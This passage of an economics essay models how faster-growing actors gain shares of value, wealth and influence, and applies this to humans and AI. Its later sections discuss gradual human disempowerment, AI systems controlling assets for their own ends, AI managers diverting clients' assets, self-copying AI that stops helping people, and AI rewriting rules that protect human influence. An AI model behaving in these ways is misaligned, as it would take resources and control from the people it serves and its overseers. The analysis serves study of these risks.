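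Trammell and Patel disagree with Kaufmann for another reason. If most income comes from capital, parents with many children leave less to each, so large families gain people without gaining a larger share of wealth. They add that this would change if governments permanently capped the ratio between the highest income and the median. The future might then belong to the groups with the highest birth rates.

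## Shares of quantity, value and fixed resources

Large families can raise a group's share of the population while its share of wealth falls, so whether the group is gaining depends on the measure. In the basic model all units are identical, like the dollars in Hardin's bank. But countries, industries and workers mostly supply different things, which economists compare by market value. If an actor's product falls in price as it becomes plentiful, the actor can outgrow its rival a thousandfold in quantity and still lose share of total value.

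### How prices offset growth

How far the price falls depends on how easily buyers switch between products, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one product becomes 1 percent more plentiful relative to another, its relative price must fall by about 1/σ percent before buyers will take the extra amount. Products are called substitutes when σ is above one, like two brands of coffee, and complements when σ is below one, like left and right shoes.

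Let R be the faster actor's quantity divided by the slower actor's. If σ is constant, the ratio of their prices is

p₁/p₂ = a·R^(−1/σ),

where a depends on buyers' tastes and the units of measurement. Multiplying by R gives the ratio of values, V:

V = a·R^((σ−1)/σ).

The logarithm of R rises by Δ a year, so the logarithm of V changes by Δ(σ − 1)/σ a year. The table assumes a growth-rate gap of 10 percentage points and that both actors' output has the same value at the start.

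| σ | Yearly change in the log value ratio | Faster actor's share of value after 50 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (identical products) | +10 points | 99.3% | 100% |
| 2 | +5 points | 92% | 100% |
| 1.1 | +0.9 points | 61% | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | −1.1 points | 36% | 0% |
| 0.5 | −10 points | 0.7% | 0% |

In every row, the faster actor's quantity grows 148-fold relative to its rival's over those 50 years. When σ is 2, the faster actor's share of value takes 92 years to rise from half to 99 percent, twice as long as with identical products. When σ is 0.5, the slower actor's share of value rises instead, as quickly as the faster actor's would with identical products.

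Trammell and Patel illustrate the low-σ case with a desert in which a few people own all the oases. Any one owner who digs a new oasis earns more. If all of them dig until the desert is a swamp, they have many times as much water to sell, but its price falls by an even larger factor, so their combined income falls.

Computing has followed this pattern for decades. The number of transistors in the world has grown about a trillionfold, yet computing's share of the economy has fallen, according to a finding by the economist Chad Jones that Patel mentioned in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*. The pattern may not last. Patel added that although far more computing power now exists, renting an H100, a chip for running AI, costs more than it did three years ago because better AI models have created more valuable uses for it. New uses can change σ itself, so an estimate from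 one period may mislead in the next.

### Baumol's slow-growing services

In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), the economist William Baumol described how slow growers can hold or gain value. In his model, labour is the only cost and everyone earns the same hourly wage. Output per hour grows at a constant rate in one sector, such as manufacturing, and stays fixed in the other. His extreme example of a sector with fixed output per hour is live music, since a half-hour horn quintet takes five players a total of two and a half hours of work however productive factories become. If factory productivity and wages both grow continuously at 2 percent a year, the cost of a manufactured product stays the same, while the quintet's cost rises without limit and is 7.4 times as high after a century.

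Demand determines what happens to a stagnant sector such as quintet performance. If buyers always spend the same fraction of their money on each sector (σ = 1), the stagnant sector keeps its share of spending while its output becomes negligible relative to manufacturing. If buyers insist on the two outputs in a fixed ratio (σ = 0), workers have to move into the stagnant sector to maintain that ratio. If each sector starts with half the workers, the stagnant one has 88 percent of them after a century and receives 88 percent of spending. The economy's growth rate falls from 1 percent to about 0.24 percent over that century because fewer people work in manufacturing, where productivity is rising.

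Baumol expected theatres, fine restaurants and handmade furniture to become luxuries or be left to amateurs. But he thought people would go on paying for education, retailing and city services, so the costs of these services would keep rising, though nobody would be at fault.

Farming shows the same process from the side of the fast-growing sector. About 40 percent of American workers were in farming in 1900 and fewer than 2 percent are today, according to Imas's *What will be scarce?* (April 2026). Farms became far more productive, food prices fell, and people spent a smaller share of their income on food. Prices explain only part of this shift. Imas cites an estimate by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri that rising incomes account for over 75 percent of such movements between sectors, because richer people want different things. The formula with constant σ assumes that people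 divide their spending in the same way whether they are rich or poor, so it can get the size of a shift badly wrong, and sometimes the direction.

### Trade and countries' shares of world income

The formula also takes growth rates as given, but falling prices reduce the incentive to keep expanding. Acemoglu and Ventura (2002), in *The World Income Distribution*, built a model of the world economy on this effect. Each country makes its own range of goods. In isolation, it could grow forever by accumulating capital, and a country with more patient savers would outgrow the rest. With trade, a country that accumulates quickly puts more of its goods on the world market, so their price falls relative to the price of its imports. The return on its capital falls too, and it saves less, until it grows at the same rate as the other countries.

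A lasting difference in patience therefore leads to a finite difference in income. Suppose savers in two small countries discount the future at 2 and 3 percent a year and the world economy grows at 2 percent. In isolation, the countries' growth rates would differ by one point forever. With trade, and with Acemoglu and Ventura's figures of 2.6 for σ and 30 percent of income for exports, the more patient country's income settles at about 3.3 times the other's. Because σ is above one, the faster country's share of value would keep rising if growth rates stayed fixed, but it stops rising because the gap between the rates closes. This narrowing of the gap weakens if countries trade less or make more similar goods, and vanishes if they don't trade or their goods are identical.

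The evidence for the effect is indirect. In the raw data for 1965–85, Acemoglu and Ventura found no relation between a country's growth and the change in its export prices relative to its import prices. They argue that technological progress hides the effect, since it can raise growth and export earnings together. They therefore isolated the growth that came from countries catching up with their own long-run level of income. Each extra percentage point of such growth went with a fall of 0.6 points in relative export prices. This estimate assumes that a country's initial income affects those prices only through its growth. The model predicts that countries close about 1.1 percent of the distance to their long-run position each year, but the observed figure is about 2 percent, so other forces, such as copied technology, probably account for much of the catching up.

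### Labour's share of income

Labour and capital are also two suppliers, one of which usually grows faster. Accumulating capital raises workers' share of income if the elasticity of substitution between the two, σ, is below one, and lowers it if σ is above one. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to send nearly all income to the owners of capital, but they accept that σ has been low so far. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been highly substitutable for labour in the United States. Their prediction therefore requires machines to become better substitutes for labour than they have been.

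The economist Pascual Restrepo shows how it could change whatever σ was before. In the model of Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, AI can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power, or compute, and the supply of compute grows without limit. Suppose a machine needs α units of compute to do one worker's job. Employing the worker frees α units for other uses, so the economy can treat that worker as α extra units of compute. Let Q be the stock of compute and H the compute that it would take to replace all human work. If doubling all inputs doubles output, then output is

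Y = A(Q + H),

where A is the output from one unit of compute. Workers and compute have become perfect substitutes. Each worker earns Aα, which stays constant, and labour's share of income is H/(Q + H), which tends to zero as Q grows. This is the basic model of shares, with human labour as an actor that doesn't grow. If Q starts equal to H and grows by 10 percent a year, labour's share falls from 50 to 1 percent in 46 years, although no wage has fallen.

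Humans' final share of compute could be extremely small. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that total compute might eventually reach 10⁵⁴. If each brain performed 10¹⁸, ten billion people would supply one part in 10²⁶ of that total.

Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AI. If they did, a group of workers could move to a zone without AI, produce as before, and earn their old wages. Some workers can still lose. People with a scarce skill earn a premium while machines can't do their job, but if better software suddenly makes the last of their tasks automatable, their wage drops to the cost of the compute that replaces them. The proof also assumes that only labour and compute are scarce. If production needs land or energy, the zone without AI has to compete for them with a much richer economy,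 and total wages could fall. The sum of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would still rise, but workers would benefit from this only if they owned some of those resources.

In this model, Restrepo distinguishes work that the economy can't grow without, such as producing energy, from work that it could keep at a fixed level, such as crafts and hospitality. People may continue to do the second kind, but they can't earn more than it would cost to replace them with compute.

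In his reply to Trammell and Patel in Economic Forces, Albrecht finds a rising capital share plausible but distinguishes it from one that reaches 100 percent. He argues that labour's share vanishes only if workers and machines are perfect substitutes, or if σ is above one and capital grows for ever. His further claim that perfect substitution would make labour worthless however little capital existed doesn't follow. Workers and machines are perfect substitutes in Restrepo's economy, yet workers keep a constant wage. Their share tends to zero only because compute keeps growing, so labour's share vanishes in both cases only if capital accumulates endlessly.

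Accumulation stops if the return on capital falls to the minimum that owners require, which was 33 percent in Albrecht's example of AI hardware. If σ is above one, the return approaches a positive floor, M, as capital becomes abundant. For σ = 2, capital's share of income equals M divided by the current return. If M is 25 percent, accumulation stops when capital's share is 25/33, or 76 percent, and workers receive the other 24 percent. If M is above 33 percent, the return never falls far enough to stop accumulation, and labour's share tends to zero. Restrepo's model can't be used to determine whether accumulation stops, because it takes the growth of compute as given.

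Albrecht reports that Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, also concluded that a labour share of zero is a "knife-edge" case. Their objection is much weaker against a small but positive share. Trammell points out in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that the consequences for inequality and influence would be much the same if labour's share settled below 5 percent, or if it stayed higher only because a few star entertainers earned a great deal.

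### What stays scarce

Capital's share could even be the one that vanishes. In a thought experiment in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026), which the blog presents as a reductio and not a forecast, capital either becomes useless without more labour or becomes so abundant that, like air, it has no price. Trammell gives a precise version of the idea. Suppose that people's wellbeing is

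10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the amount of machine-made goods per person and L the amount of goods that people value because a human provides them, such as concerts. Machine-made goods can contribute ten times as much wellbeing as human ones, and nobody needs human ones to live well. But prices follow the value of one more unit, which for machine-made goods eventually falls much faster than their quantity rises. If L stays at 1, the share of spending on human goods is 9 percent when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10.

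Imas thinks that something like this will keep labour's share above zero, though it may well fall. He expects spending to move towards what he calls the relational sector, which includes teaching, care, hospitality and crafts, where the human is part of what the customer buys. In his experiments with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Telling them that a print was the only copy raised the value of human-made work by 44 percent, but that of AI-generated work by only 21 percent. Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for any lack of a human touch, such as by giving a patient a whole team of superhuman therapists. If some patients would refuse that team at any price, his limit on wages doesn't apply to the human therapists they prefer.

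Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to approach zero in the long run. One reason he gives in the Forethought essay is that human attention is limited. A concert takes an evening, and as machine-made entertainment improves, people may prefer to spend the evening on that even if the concert is free. His main reason is that inventors keep creating new products. Singers still receive almost none of total spending, though an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on singers. People bought new products such as cars and smartphones instead. Similarly, the original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to under a fifth today because the extra soda came in hundreds of new varieties rather than as more of one rival drink.

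Imas replies that performers are too narrow a category. Relational work already employs nearly 50 million Americans, and billionaires spend heavily on handmade clothes, art and food. Trammell answers the point about billionaires persuasively. The medieval rich also spent more than the poor on human services, yet as whole societies became hundreds of times richer, people spent the extra money on new goods. The employment figure isn't conclusive either, since many nurses and teachers have their jobs because no machine can yet do them. Imas himself says economists lack the data they need on how much people would pay to keep a human in each kind of work once a machine could do it equally well.

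### Getting richer with a shrinking share

An actor whose share tends to zero can still become richer. At a growth rate of 2 percent a year, it is 7.4 times as rich after a century. Over the same period, its share falls to 27 percent if a rival of equal initial size grows at 3 percent a year, and to 5 percent if the rival grows at 5 percent. For goods that the economy can produce in growing amounts, such as food, clothes or medicine, only the sevenfold increase in wealth matters to the slower actor.

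Land is different because nobody can make much more of it. If both actors spend the same fraction of their resources on land, each holds land in proportion to its share of total resources. The slower actor in the first example goes from half of the land to 27 percent, although it pays much more for what it keeps. If it cares more about land and spends three times as large a fraction of its resources on it as its rival does, the ratio of its land to the rival's triples. But its share of the land still tends to zero, because that factor of three stays constant while its resources keep shrinking relative to the rival's.

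Whether the slower actor is worse off overall depends on how important land is. Suppose both actors spend a fraction f on land, and a 1 percent loss of land reduces the slower actor's wellbeing by f percent. In the long run its land shrinks at the rate Δ while its other goods grow at its own growth rate, g₂, so its wellbeing changes at the rate

(1 − f)g₂ − fΔ.

When land makes up 30 percent of spending (f = 0.3) and g₂ is 2 percent, the slower actor's wellbeing still rises by 1.1 percent a year if the rate gap is 1 point, but eventually falls by 0.4 percent a year if the gap is 6 points. If land made up only 5 percent of spending, the gap would have to exceed 38 points for the slower actor's wellbeing to fall.

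The fraction f can rise. The elasticity formula implies that if σ between land and other goods is below one, land's share of spending grows as everything else multiplies. The Forethought essay lists other things that may stay scarce and could in principle come to dominate spending, including minerals, beaches, historical artefacts and cleared flight paths. They are far from dominating it now. Mining, for instance, makes up 1.2 percent of the American economy.

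Scarcity helps a slower-growing actor that already owns the scarce resource. If rent on land takes 30 percent of all income, someone who owns a tenth of the land and never sells receives at least 3 percent of all income for as long as rent keeps that share, however slowly their other wealth grows. People who have to buy or rent land bear the cost.

### When influence depends on share

Influence often resembles land, because one side can gain it only if another loses it. In the Forethought essay, Trammell uses the term "contest goods" for weapons, legal services, marketing and other things people value for how much they have compared with their rivals. A country whose army has grown sevenfold in a century is no safer if the opposing army has grown twentyfold.

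Influence follows share more closely in some contests than in others. A simple model sets one side's odds of winning at Rᵐ, where R is the ratio of its resources to the other side's and m measures how decisive resources are. The slower actor in the earlier example, with 27 percent of the total, has a 27 percent chance of winning if m is 1, 12 percent if m is 2 and 38 percent if m is a half. For any fixed m above zero, its chance tends to zero as its share does.

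Trammell suggests that having fewer resources than an opponent may matter less in law than in war. Once both sides in a lawsuit can afford thorough work, the evidence largely decides the case and extra spending achieves little, so a poorer party still has a real chance of winning. In war, luck sometimes saves the smaller side, but it may matter much less when forces are very large, so that the bigger side wins almost every time.

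Voting rules can stop influence from depending directly on resources. Where each adult has one vote, a group with 90 percent of the adults and 1 percent of the wealth has 90 percent of the votes. Its voting power would shrink if another group's population grew faster, but not if another group's wealth did. Money still matters indirectly, because groups also compete through campaigns and lobbying.

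A veto protects a slower-growing actor even more fully, because its force doesn't depend on the actor's size. Britain has had a veto in the United Nations Security Council since 1945, and its shrinking share of the world economy has not weakened that legal right. But a veto can only block decisions, so it is more useful for protecting an existing arrangement than for changing one.

Votes in a company usually follow ownership, but influence can disappear in steps. Suppose two shareholders start with half each and one's holding grows one percentage point a year faster than the other's. The slower one cannot win a simple majority vote once its share falls below half. If major changes require three quarters of the votes, it can still block them for about 110 years, until its share drops below a quarter. After that, its votes cannot change the outcome of either kind of vote, even though it still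 owns almost a quarter of the company.

Equal votes and vetoes protect a slower-growing actor only while the stronger one obeys the rules and can't rewrite them. If AI grew much faster than humans, the main reason to doubt that human political influence would last is that AI might break or rewrite the rules protecting it.

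## What the model says about humans and AI

Whether AI could rewrite the rules that protect human influence depends partly on what AI has gained a large share of. People who argue that faster-growing AI will leave humans with almost nothing often treat three quantities as one. AI's share of cognitive work is the fraction of the world's writing, designing, calculating and deciding that AI systems do. Its share of assets here includes only what AI systems control for their own ends, not what they manage for human owners. Its influence over institutions is its power to shape what governments, companies and courts do.

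The human shares of work, assets and influence can differ widely. If people own every AI system, AI can do nearly all cognitive work while humans still own everything, just as machines spin most of the world's thread without owning any mills. Influence can differ from the other two because people may own a company or elect a government without understanding or directing what it does.

### AI's share of cognitive work

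The research group Epoch AI tracks how much work the world's AI chips could do if they ran agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, its researcher Jason Li estimated in November 2026 that this capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Epoch AI expects growth in capacity to slow.

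Suppose that AI does 0.1 percent of all cognitive work today, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that human cognitive work grows by 1 percent a year. If AI's work grows 4.6-fold a year, its continuous growth rate is ln 4.6, or 153 percent, which is 152 percentage points above the human rate. AI reaches half of all cognitive work when the log odds of its share rise from −6.9 to 0, which takes 4.6 years. At 2.5-fold growth, it takes 7.6 years.

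The slower figure comes from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, which estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth in sales differs from growth in the stock of chips, but if sales kept growing at that rate, the stock would eventually grow as fast.

The assumed starting share matters little. Lowering it to 0.01 percent of cognitive work adds 1.5 years to the time AI takes to reach half at the faster pace, and 2.5 years at the slower one. A slowdown matters much more, as the table shows.

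| Growth of AI's cognitive work | Years from 0.1 to 50 percent | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6-fold a year | 4.6 | 100% |
| 2.5-fold a year | 7.6 | 100% |
| 4.6-fold at first, rate gap halves every 5 years | 7.2 | 98% |
| 4.6-fold at first, rate gap halves every 3 years | never | 41% |
| 4.6-fold at first, rate gap halves every 2 years | never | 7% |

One year of data can't distinguish between these cases. The example also assumes that AI's work grows in step with its capacity, which requires enough demand. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents could run on the hardware that manufacturers are likely to produce from 2025 through 2027. Running the most capable current models day and night, that hardware could supply as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers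 in the United States. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could match the hours of 8 billion workers. These figures don't account for the agents' speed, which can be much higher than people's, or the quality of their work, which varies.

Li and Bye think demand may not keep up. If the leading AI developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach an annual rate of about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But selling 20 percent of the projected computing power at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion. To sell that much for $1 trillion, developers would have to cut prices by roughly 60 to 80 percent. AI's share of the value of cognitive work could therefore rise much more slowly than its share of the hours.

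*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy that needs both hardware (physical capital, including chips and robots) and cognitive work from humans or AI. Once AI can do every essential cognitive task, cognitive work becomes plentiful and hardware becomes the bottleneck. Hardware's share of income then tends to 100 percent, while the shares for human work and AI software both tend to zero. If people own the hardware, they receive nearly all the income even though AI does nearly all the cognitive work. Most people own little hardware, however, so the income would not spread widely, and the share paid as wages would vanish even if, as in Restrepo's model, total wages didn't fall.

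### Assets that AI systems control

Data on computing power don't measure how much AI systems control for themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) proposes measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and tracking how much AI systems spend without supervision. Without such measurements, an example has to use invented numbers.

Suppose AI systems control 1 percent of all assets, and those assets grow 5 percentage points a year faster than human-owned ones. AI controls half after 92 years and 99 percent after 184. If 0.5 percent of AI's assets pass into human savings each year, humans' share settles at 10 percent, by the τ/Δ rule for transfers. The transfer delays the date at which AI controls half by only 13 years, but after 200 years humans own 11 percent with the transfer and 0.4 percent without it. If people spend the payments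 instead of saving them, humans own only about 1 percent by then.

Spending alone could create a gap of 5 percentage points in growth rates. At equal returns, this would happen if people spent 5 percent of their wealth each year while AI systems, in the role of Trammell and Patel's thrifty owner, reinvested everything. If people spent 2 percent, AI systems would need 230 years to reach half of total wealth.

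Growiec and colleagues describe a "dual human–TAI economy", where transformative AI (TAI) means AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. At first, companies own the AI and keep its earnings. Later, AI systems might control those earnings. Managers seeking to maximise profits might give them this control, courts might recognise them as legal persons, or they might act through human "puppets" or outside the law. Humans and AI would then accumulate physical capital side by side. Even if AI respected human property, the human share of the economy would gradually vanish as the human part stagnated and the AI part boomed. Meanwhile, inequality among humans might rise at first and then fall.

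This scenario requires a lasting gap between the growth rates of human-owned and AI-owned capital, and secure property rights alone don't imply one. A human economy that runs on human thinking would soon have more machines than it could use well, so the return on its capital would fall. But if people could rent their machines to the AI economy or buy shares in it, they would earn its higher return. Their share would then fall only if they spent a larger fraction of their wealth than AI systems did. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave preferences and market design unspecified, so their framework doesn't determine whether people would have this option.

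The computing data support the model's assumption that AI's cognitive work will grow faster than people's, but the account of how AI might come to own capital is speculation about future law and business practice.

Most of their paper concerns a world in which AI remains aligned with human interests and people still own the capital. For that world they favour universal basic capital, which gives everyone a non-transferable right to part of the income from capital. Its payments rise automatically as the capital stock grows. A basic income would need a rule to keep pace, and owners of capital would have a reason to lobby against that rule. In a dual economy, universal basic capital would preserve humans' share only if it included claims on the capital that AI controlled.

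### Influence when institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose influence even if no AI system tried to seize power. People influence institutions through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also because institutions need them. American workers receive about 60 percent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, so companies have to attract workers and please customers. Governments need people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think that being needed may matter more than voting, but that people overlook it because every society so far has needed its people.

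In this account, competition gradually makes companies and states less dependent on people. A company that replaces staff with cheaper and faster AI can outgrow one that doesn't, and a state that automates its army can gain an advantage over its rivals. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. If machines also do the policing, officials can no longer refuse orders, and protest becomes much less effective.

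Culture could change in a similar way. An ideology that badly harmed its followers used to weaken the communities that spread it, which limited how far it could spread. If AI systems can spread ideas without human help, that limit disappears.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than ever but direct a shrinking part of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have new means of making and sharing art but little influence over the states around them. In the absolute case, AI outbids people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can no longer afford necessities.

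The obvious remedy is for governments to tax AI and support their citizens, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this gives the state economic power over people who no longer have any over it. The transfer model shows why this matters. The τ/Δ result assumes that the transfer rate τ stays fixed while humans' share shrinks. Suppose instead that people can secure transfers only in proportion to their share, so that τ = k(1 − s), where s is AI's share and k is a constant. AI's share then changes according to

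ds/dt = s(Δ(1 − s) − k(1 − s)) = (Δ − k)s(1 − s).

This is the basic logistic equation with a smaller gap, so if k is below Δ, humans' share tends to zero. If the transfer rate in the earlier example started at 0.5 percent and fell with humans' share, AI would control half after 102 years instead of 92, but humans would not keep the 10 percent. A guaranteed transfer and one that people have to keep winning can start at the same rate but lead to different outcomes.

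Kulveit and colleagues' argument therefore depends on two assumptions of the model: that replacing people brings a lasting growth advantage, and that nothing passes back to people once they have lost influence. They support the first by pointing to the economic and military incentives to adopt AI. Their best evidence for the second is rentier states, whose governments live on oil or similar income and depend less on taxes. These governments can often ignore most of the population while paying off elites and the army.

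Rentier states show what can happen when a government stops needing its citizens' taxes, but the comparison is limited. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast the dependence on taxes that helped create them. But even the richest oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, and a government that needed no people at all might behave worse.

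### Whether AI keeps depending on people

In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would depend on people and therefore treat them kindly. Lo and Zhao examine when this would be true in their model of helpful and self-copying AI systems. In the model, helping can benefit a system because humans restore helpful systems after a shared failure. They measure the AI population in units of computing power.

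Suppose humans offer no other reward and never mistake an unhelpful system for a helpful one. The share of systems that help, in the lineage that grows fastest, is then

p/c − (1 − p)h,

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here p is the chance of a failure in each AI generation, c is the fraction of its resources that a system gives up by helping, and h is AI's ability to restore itself divided by humans' ability to restore it. If p is 2 percent and c is 10 percent, a fifth of systems help when AI can't restore itself at all. None help once h reaches about 0.2, even though humans can still restore about five times as much as AI can. Dependence can thus stop protecting people long before AI becomes fully independent.

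AI's relative ability to restore itself can rise in two ways. A lineage may invest in its own repairs. If this protects it more than spending the same resources on helping people would, selection favours lineages that stop helping altogether. Growth alone can also raise AI's relative ability, because a fixed human capacity for repairs has to cover more systems. If AI can grow without human repairs, helping eventually disappears even though the technology hasn't changed.

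People may also stop rewarding helpful systems. Checking how a system has behaved takes effort, but everyone may benefit from the help it encourages. In the model, people who check pass the habit to their descendants, but if the benefits are shared equally, they have fewer descendants than people who don't. This evolution would take many human generations, but companies and governments could be tempted to leave the checking to others much sooner.

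Humans may die out even if some AI systems help them. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful systems raise human population growth, that self-directed systems lower it, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If the two effects are equally strong per system and can grow without limit, humans survive only if at least half of all systems help. In the example above, at most a fifth do, so the human population shrinks towards zero, provided that AI can outgrow it without human repairs.

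If more than the required share help, both populations grow without limit, an outcome Lo and Zhao call coexistence. AI can still grow far faster than humans, so coexistence does not guarantee humans a fixed share of anything.

People are better protected when AI depends completely on them for repairs. A decline in the human population then leaves AI more vulnerable to failures, so AI shrinks too, its harmful effects weaken, and people can recover. Lo and Zhao prove that under these conditions the human population almost surely doesn't tend to zero, even when too few systems help to sustain human growth.

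If AI can restore itself and grow on its own, luck may decide whether the human population grows or collapses. Lo and Zhao simulated a case in which more people meant more capacity for repairs, so AI had more reason to help. In one run, five failures in the first human generation slowed AI down, which gave the human population time to grow. By the fourth generation, enough AI systems were helping to keep it growing. Another run began in the same state but had only one early failure, and the human population collapsed. Humans reached the safe level within ten generations in 52 percent of 1,000 runs.

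These results rely on the model's rule that the type with the highest long-run log growth takes over, and on AI's growth depending on human repairs. Lo and Zhao chose the numbers for illustration, so the 52 percent is not a forecast. The conclusion about survival depends most on the assumption that self-directed AI harms people. If such systems had no effect on human population growth, people could survive without help from AI, though their relative share might still become negligible.

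### Human ownership and its enforcement

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson objects that people don't have to compete with AI to keep their wealth, because they can own capital and have AI invest it. If AI systems receive no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do, competition among easily copied systems should push their pay down to the cost of the computing power they run on, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI's income at more than 50 percent. Davidson does expect wealth and power to become highly concentrated, but among a small number of people rather than AI systems.

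In the model's terms, he denies that there is a lasting growth gap between human-owned and AI-owned assets, or that AI owns any assets at all. Investors already own companies they don't manage, which supports his view. Even modest taxes could matter. If AI-controlled assets earned 10 percent a year, a 5 percent tax on those earnings would provide the 0.5 percent transfer in the earlier example. A 50 percent tax would transfer 5 percent of the assets each year, which equals the whole growth gap. If people saved the proceeds, AI's share would tend to zero.

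The argument about wages is weaker. As one commenter on Davidson's essay replied, some companies earn more than their costs despite competition and reinvest the difference, and some AI systems could do the same. A few AI systems that saved could grow from a tiny share, even if most had nothing to save.

Ownership also protects people only if AI managers act in their interest. Suppose all assets earn the same return, but AI managers divert 1 percent of their clients' assets to themselves each year. Humans' share then falls by 26 percent in 30 years and halves every 69 years. Over centuries, even a diversion this small would be enough for human ownership to fail if nobody stopped it. Davidson's view that AI would have to be badly misaligned for ownership to fail is more plausible over a few decades.

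Kulveit replied in the comments that property rights depend on a state that enforces them. This was already true when most people lived on wages, but another commenter pointed out that losing property does more harm when wages disappear. Someone who loses their savings and has no wages to fall back on may starve. If owners can't enforce their claims, their recorded share of wealth no longer measures what they control.

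Kulveit also argued that people can remain owners or rulers in name while losing any real say. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, still collects money in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how to spend it. Another commenter objected that English kings didn't lose their power gradually. Charles I lost a war and was executed, and Parliament's supporters overthrew James II. On this reading, the history of the monarchy is closer to a violent AI takeover than to a gradual loss of influence, though it still shows that a legal title can survive long after the power behind it has gone.

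Davidson doubts that the leaders of the main states and AI companies would let themselves lose control if they had truthful AI advisers. There are few of them, which should make coordination easier. The distribution of hardware partly supports this. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. But a commenter replied that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a century and their AI then does as it pleases. Each leader who accepted would put pressure on the others to do the same.

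Davidson also argues that people can respond to a gradual loss of influence as it happens. This argument is more convincing for assets than for work. In the examples above, AI takes 92 years to control half of all assets but less than eight years to do half of all cognitive work. If people lose bargaining power when institutions stop needing their work, they may have to secure their claims in the first few years.

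Davidson suggests, among other things, that the state give everyone capital once, require them to invest it and let them spend only the interest. This could protect people from poverty without repeated payments, but it would not preserve their share, because capital stops growing if its owner spends all the interest.

### The comparison with the aristocracy

A shrinking share need not make a group worse off. Industrialisation greatly reduced the aristocracy's share of wealth and power, yet many aristocrats lived better than their ancestors because the whole economy had grown. Commoners gained too. Similarly, humans could become richer by trading with a much larger AI economy, living on income from their land, companies and investments as retired people do now. If AI systems have interests that matter morally, their gains would also count, as the commoners' gains did.

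According to the argument, humans' share may tend to zero, but this is not necessarily bad. The argument depends on two conditions: the human economy keeps growing in absolute terms, and humans can buy what they need. Suppose human resources grow by 2 percent a year and AI's by 7. If people spend 5 percent of their resources on land and other things in fixed supply, the wellbeing formula for a slower-growing actor implies that their wellbeing rises by 1.65 percent a year in the long run. If they spend 30 percent, it falls by 0.1 percent a year. Prices for land and energy could rise enough to put people in the second case, which is how Kulveit and colleagues expect absolute disempowerment to begin.

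The comparison also depends on who gained power. Aristocrats lost power to other people, who needed the same food, air and living space and made laws that protected former aristocrats along with themselves. Law can protect the weak: most people live in reasonable safety even though any individual is powerless against the rest of society combined. But the people who enforce those laws need that protection too. AI systems might not need laws that protect human bodies or homes, and they might be able to change those laws.

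Aristocrats could also join the class that was replacing them, by investing in railways, entering a profession or marrying into business families. People whose work was no longer needed could join an AI economy only as investors, and only if its rules allowed it.
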